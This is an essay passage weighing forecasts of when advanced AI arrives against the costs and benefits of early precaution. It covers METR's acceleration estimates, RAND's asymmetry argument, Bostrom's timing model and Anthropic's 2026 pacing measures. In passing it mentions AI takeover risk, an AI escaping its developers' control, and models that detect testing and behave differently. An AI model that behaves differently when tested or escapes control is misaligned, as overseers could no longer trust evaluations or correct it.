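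The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group best known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027", show how quickly a verdict on timing can change. By January 2026 its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. Anyone judging the group that winter could fairly have said it had been too early. But in April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

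On 5 November, the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, published an estimate that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, five months ahead of their original scenario. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

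Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4 percent. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and outsiders can't easily tell which. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but she hadn't seen the redacted parts either.

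METR's public tests are easier to check. They measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. This was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that it had risen to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. In January 2026 Cotra had guessed 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called that much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, though that estimate was very uncertain. The November figure is close to her original guess, but the harder tasks make the comparison rough.

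### The sceptics and the alarmed in late 2026

The time horizon covers tasks whose answers a computer can check, and some sceptics doubt that success at these tasks carries over to messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's tests with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. METR found a similar weakness when it set tasks that needed judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

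In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and public bodies take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. American factories took two to four decades to get most of the benefit from electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this slow pace to give people time to notice problems and correct them. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of misuse than restrict AI for fear of superintelligence, because they think restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave everyone else less prepared.

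Faster progress on tests doesn't refute them, because their argument is mainly about adoption. The argument is weakest where harm doesn't depend on adoption. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, and an AI might escape its developers' control before any customer has used it.

Christiano has moved furthest in the other direction. According to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a podcast in which he said he thought a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until safety and security had improved a great deal.

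Events since 2015 support people who wanted to pay attention to advanced AI early. Ng's "hundreds of years" now looks far too long, and few informed people would still call the subject as remote as overpopulation on Mars. But the early arrival of advanced AI doesn't mean that it will cause a catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the chance of advanced AI within ten years at 10 percent, and the chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The combined probability is 1 in 10,000, slightly below the 1 in 8,000 at which the $10 billion precaution breaks even. If the chance of advanced AI rises to 50 percent, the combined probability becomes 1 in 2,000 and the precaution is well worth its cost. For someone who puts the chance that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe at 1 in a million, the precaution still costs more than it is worth.

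People disagree about both figures. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared about 9,200 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and found that the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what, rather than about values. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts, but the findings suggest that much of the dispute would remain even with better forecasts, because these wouldn't settle whether people could recover.

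### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma." AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about its risks takes time to gather and assess. Officials who act early may impose rules that don't work or weren't needed, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may leave people exposed to harm that has become hard to prevent.

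Two features make the dilemma worse for AI than it was for asbestos or CFCs. Some models can now detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than it looks. AI companies also hold the best evidence about how fast AI is speeding up its own development, as METR's redactions show, and waiting won't give the public that evidence unless someone makes the companies share it.

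A common answer is to agree in advance on what evidence would trigger stronger measures. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should abandon their assumptions about slow progress if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or substantially automates more than half of AI research. AI may meet the first condition soon. Two 40-hour weeks is about three times METR's 27 hours, so at a doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach that length about six months after November 2026, though they would still fail half the time. Sarma and colleagues also warn against expecting triggers to work automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but people argued over what each one meant, and none changed policy dramatically on its own.

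### RAND's asymmetry of costs

RAND's case for preparing early is much like the general argument about existential risk. If AI that transforms society arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, people may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments may regulate in a panic. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a country that prepared in the 2020s will have paid for some testing laboratories and technical staff too soon, but most will have been useful anyway.

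The usual objections to precaution are that it takes money from present problems, prevents inventions that nobody can count, and could justify almost unlimited spending. RAND adds that rules on AI may favour large companies, discourage open-source development and hamper defensive uses of the technology.

RAND proposes favouring measures that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives. Its main examples are expert staff in government, the ability to test AI models, continuous tracking of their abilities, and forums where countries can coordinate. For policies that make sense only on a particular timetable, such as strict safety rules that assume AGI is near, it would have officials state the assumption and revisit it. For dangerous capabilities, it would plan for the shorter timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building a testing centre too soon.

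This is sensible for testing and monitoring, which are cheap and unlikely to do harm, but it has two weaknesses. First, RAND concedes that many of these preparations would not be ready under the shortest credible timelines. An agency that takes five years to build won't help if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. Second, RAND wants governments to keep supporting AI research and computing infrastructure whatever the timeline, but whether they should also depends on how dangerous advanced AI is. Such support may be right if advanced AI is safe, but if it isn't, the support brings the danger closer.

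### What early worry may have cost

Some critics of early AI rules say the rules would hurt small firms. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required safety plans for the largest AI models. It would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which no ordinary start-up could afford. Ng and other opponents answered that start-ups build on large models that other companies release for free, and that those companies might stop releasing them if they became liable for misuse. The governor vetoed the bill. A narrower law followed in 2025, and its strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Lawmakers can therefore spare small firms most of the direct burden, but indirect harm is harder to rule out.

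Critics also complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Nature*'s editors made this complaint in the June 2023 editorial that provoked Price's "big bang, low bar". A month earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The editors replied that such talk suits technology companies, lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate, and slows regulation of biased decisions, surveillance and misinformation. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender (2026), in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, similarly object to the phrase "runaway model" because it blames a company's product for the company's poor security.

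The point about blame is fair, but there is some evidence against the claim about attention. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about bias or misinformation, which still concerned them more. But legislators have limited time, so a parliament could still neglect one problem while it debates the other.

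The most serious charge against early worry is that it helped create the danger. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference organised by the institute now called MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI, but it had since turned to studying the risks. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if nobody could stop AI, it would be better for someone other than Google to build it first. They founded OpenAI that December. Staff who wanted more emphasis on safety left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI.

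Altman may have been teasing a critic, and worry wasn't the only cause. Neural networks had begun to beat other methods by 2012, large companies were already investing in them, and Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017 while trying to improve translation. Without the worriers, someone would probably still have built systems like today's, but perhaps some years later and with fewer companies racing. If so, the early warnings used up some of the lead time they were meant to provide. As with Szilárd's fear of a German bomb, the harm came less from the warning than from the remedy people chose, which was to build the technology first. This harm belongs in q, the chance that a precaution brings about the catastrophe it should prevent, and it could outweigh all the others.

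### Putting a price on each error

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to reduce a risk of death of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at the usual $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying, which is more than a year's output per American. After allowing for the possibility that the money achieves little, Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year to reduce the risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight.

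The break-even rule gives a similar answer. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so removing 1 percent of a 1 percent risk is worth $340 billion, slightly more than 1 percent of American output (about $300 billion). The weak point is again r, the share of the risk that the money removes. Few people know how to do this research, and nobody has shown that spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year would achieve even that small reduction.

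Nick Bostrom puts a price on delay. His 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people now alive, all of whom will die fairly soon without some great advance in medicine. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly risk of death corresponds to a life of about 1,400 years. If P is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

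(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any P below about 97 percent.

That figure is less reckless than it sounds, because it compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it, a choice hardly anyone faces. A delay is much easier to justify than never building it. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile if safety work in that year brings the chance down to about 9.3 percent. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best course is often to move quickly until a powerful system exists, then pause briefly before full deployment to make it safe, because researchers can learn most at that stage. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations,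 and people who count them would accept a far longer delay for a far smaller reduction in risk.

### Slowing down in 2026

Some developers have begun to slow down slightly. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

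Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long each step would delay full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, did the same for superintelligence.

| Measure | Median delay, according to Lifland | Delay to superintelligence, according to Gould and Bostock |
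|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated white-collar work | 37 days |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every new model | 2 months and 3.5–5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The six-week delay achieves so little because the rest of the company's research continues. A waiting period achieves more because it applies to every new model, though researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The two sets of results aren't independent, since Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, and METR's November estimate had just differed unexpectedly from that model's earlier forecasts.

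A measure that delays AI can easily be worthwhile and still be far from enough. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day rule would provide about a third of a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the new offer to slowing to 85. But Bostrom estimates that even a delay of two or three days would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.005 percentage points.

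Amodei rejects a complete pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause at once and try to negotiate an international slowdown, and would resume only if China refused. He doubts that a slowdown in the United States alone could provide enough time, because the American lead over China is much shorter than the many years he thinks safety requires.

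Neither country could rely on such an agreement without a way to check that the other was keeping it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a deliberate slowdown. This preparation would be useful even to people who hope never to slow down. But inspectors, monitoring equipment and treaties usually take years to arrange. The request probably came too late if AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, but it came in good time if that takes until the 2040s.
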